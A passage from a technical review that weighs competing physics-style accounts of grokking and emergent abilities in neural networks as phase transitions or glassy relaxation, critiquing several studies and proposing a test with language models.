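Another account of the delay in grokking compares a memorizing network to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to settle into a crystal. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025), the weights correspond to the molecules and the training loss to the energy. Memorization corresponds to the rapid cooling, and generalization to a slow relaxation toward a more stable arrangement.

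Zhang and colleagues tested the idea that ordinary training cools the network too fast by building an optimizer, WanD, based on a method for simulating molecules. WanD eliminated grokking without constraining the weights and found generalizing solutions with a large weight norm. This is good evidence that the delay in generalization depends on how training searches for a solution. It doesn't show that ordinary networks relax the way glass does, because a better search method would also help under other theories.

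Ersoy and Wiesner instead explain the wait by a barrier that random variation between batches has to push the network across. Their linear networks do have a first-order transition in a control parameter, the strength β of the penalty on large weights. Consider a feature of strength s in a three-layer network, and let λ be how strongly the network has learned it. The feature contributes

½ (λ − s)² + (3β/2) λ^(2/3)

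to the total loss. Near λ = 0 the penalty rises more steeply than the error falls, so an unlearned feature is always at a local minimum. If β is small enough, there is a second minimum, at which the network has learned the feature. As β decreases, the lowest point of the loss jumps from λ = 0 to λ = s/2. The barrier between the minima appears through the same kind of saddle-node bifurcation that Truong and colleagues attribute to double descent. In a two-layer network the penalty is proportional to λ itself, and there is no barrier.

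When Ersoy and Wiesner slowly changed β in a network learning features of strength 0.9 and 0.8, the network gained or lost them at β values of 0.42 and 0.36, close to the 0.41 and 0.35 that the formula predicts. The network had 170 weights, and they didn't enlarge it. A formula's minimum can jump from one point to another in a system of any size. In physics, noise would blur this jump in a small system, and it would become sharp only as the system grew.

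Their evidence on escape is less convincing. For the weaker feature, the two minima are equally low at β ≈ 0.295. The stated setting for most of the escape experiments is β = 0.32, where the formula gives a loss of 0.340 with the feature learned and 0.320 without it. The state the network escaped to should therefore have the higher loss. One caption gives β as 0.03, so the stated setting may be wrong.

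They also tested the standard law for escape by thermal noise:

ln (waiting time) = constant + barrier height / noise level.

The noise level is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. Waiting times at five step sizes fitted a straight line closely (R² = 0.991), but its slope implies a barrier about 50 times as high as the one they calculated from the loss. They attribute the difference to the many directions in which 170 weights can move, but in the formula they use, this changes only the constant, not the slope. The thermal law may also be wrong for training noise. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reviews work in which the escape rate follows a power law instead, or depends mainly on single large jumps.

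### Where the accounts conflict

| Account | What varies | Is there a barrier? | Evidence of sharpening with size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues | Noise, data or width, after unlimited training | Two competing minima | Yes, for feature learning in the cubic task |
| Žunkovič and Ilievski | Time | No | Not needed, since the singularity is exact in their models |
| Bi and colleagues | Training fraction | Unresolved | Yes, up to p = 397 |
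| Wang | Time | Not part of the account | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Time | No entropy barrier | Not a claim about a sharp transition |
| Ersoy and Wiesner | Penalty strength, then time | Yes, in the loss | No |

The clearest disagreement is about barriers. According to Ersoy and Wiesner, the first-order picture of Rubin and colleagues involves an entropy barrier, and Zhang and colleagues looked for one and found none. An entropy barrier is a bottleneck where few settings of the weights lead from one state to the other. Ersoy and Wiesner describe a barrier in the loss, so Zhang and colleagues' finding doesn't count directly against it.

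Bi and colleagues also consider the glass account a less natural fit for their data, because a general slowdown wouldn't obviously make the curves cross at a shared point. But their runs stopped after at most 40,000 steps, and networks take longer to generalize near the boundary, so some that still looked disordered might have reorganized later. The temperature at which a liquid stiffens into glass depends on how fast it cools. Similarly, the boundary in a glassy network should move to smaller training fractions as training gets longer, whereas at a true phase transition it should settle at a fixed value.

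The two accounts could also both be right. Water has a definite freezing point, yet very pure water can stay liquid below it for a long time. A network could similarly have a sharp boundary between memorizing and generalizing states but cross it slowly. Comparing networks that have already grokked with new ones would then help to determine the order of the transition. Varma and colleagues found that grokked networks lost their test accuracy when trained further on too little data. If the transition is first-order, grokked networks should keep generalizing at some training fractions where new networks get stuck memorizing, whereas if it is continuous, both should end in the same state, given enough time.

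### Do language models meet the standard?

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, using five seeds and up to 600 epochs. They examined the text the model generated during training. Around epochs 230–250, several measures changed together while the loss curve stayed smooth. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of different incorrect words peaked and then fell.

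Hong and Hong's main order parameter is the dispersion of correct words. They divided the generated text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct ones in each, and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. Events that occur at random with a low probability give a value of about 1. The dispersion fell from about 1 to well below 1 for correct words and rose toward 1 for incorrect words. They interpret this as a reorganization from scattered successes to regular usage.

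However, a simpler change would produce the same pattern. Suppose each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others. The number of correct words in a 21-word window has a mean of 21q and a variance of 21q(1 − q), so the dispersion is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. As q rises from 10% to 80%, the dispersion falls from 0.9 to 0.2 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.8 for incorrect ones. The second statistic, which measures how far the counts are from a Poisson distribution, would shift for the same reason. The two measures therefore mostly show that the model was getting more words right.

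Hong and Hong also suggest that the temporary increase in the number of distinct errors shows the model crossing a barrier, as in a first-order transition. But the increase could also occur because the model begins to write longer words, which can be misspelled in many more ways. There are 676 possible two-letter strings and 17,576 three-letter ones.

Even if the change was abrupt, it happened over the course of training. Hong and Hong treat the training epoch as the control parameter and say that the minima in Rubin and colleagues' theory trade places when "regularization strength or training time increases", but training time plays no part in that theory. Hong and Hong also trained only one size of model and leave other sizes to future work, so nobody can tell whether the change would get sharper in larger models, stay equally broad, or disappear. The result is compatible with a phase transition,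 a smooth crossover, or fast learning of one skill.

Emergent abilities raise a further problem. They are usually plotted against model size, which makes model size the control parameter, so it can't also be the system size that goes to infinity. Making the model larger only moves it further past the threshold. Zhao and colleagues found two groups of seeds near such thresholds. These resemble coexisting phases, but showing that they are would require a second quantity that can be increased as the system size.

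The biography experiment by Gu and colleagues suggests how to set up such a test. The control parameter could be the share of biographies in the training data, and the order parameter could be recall of the facts. Researchers would increase the number of biographies and the model size together, and check whether the jump in recall gets steadily sharper and settles at a fixed share of biographies.
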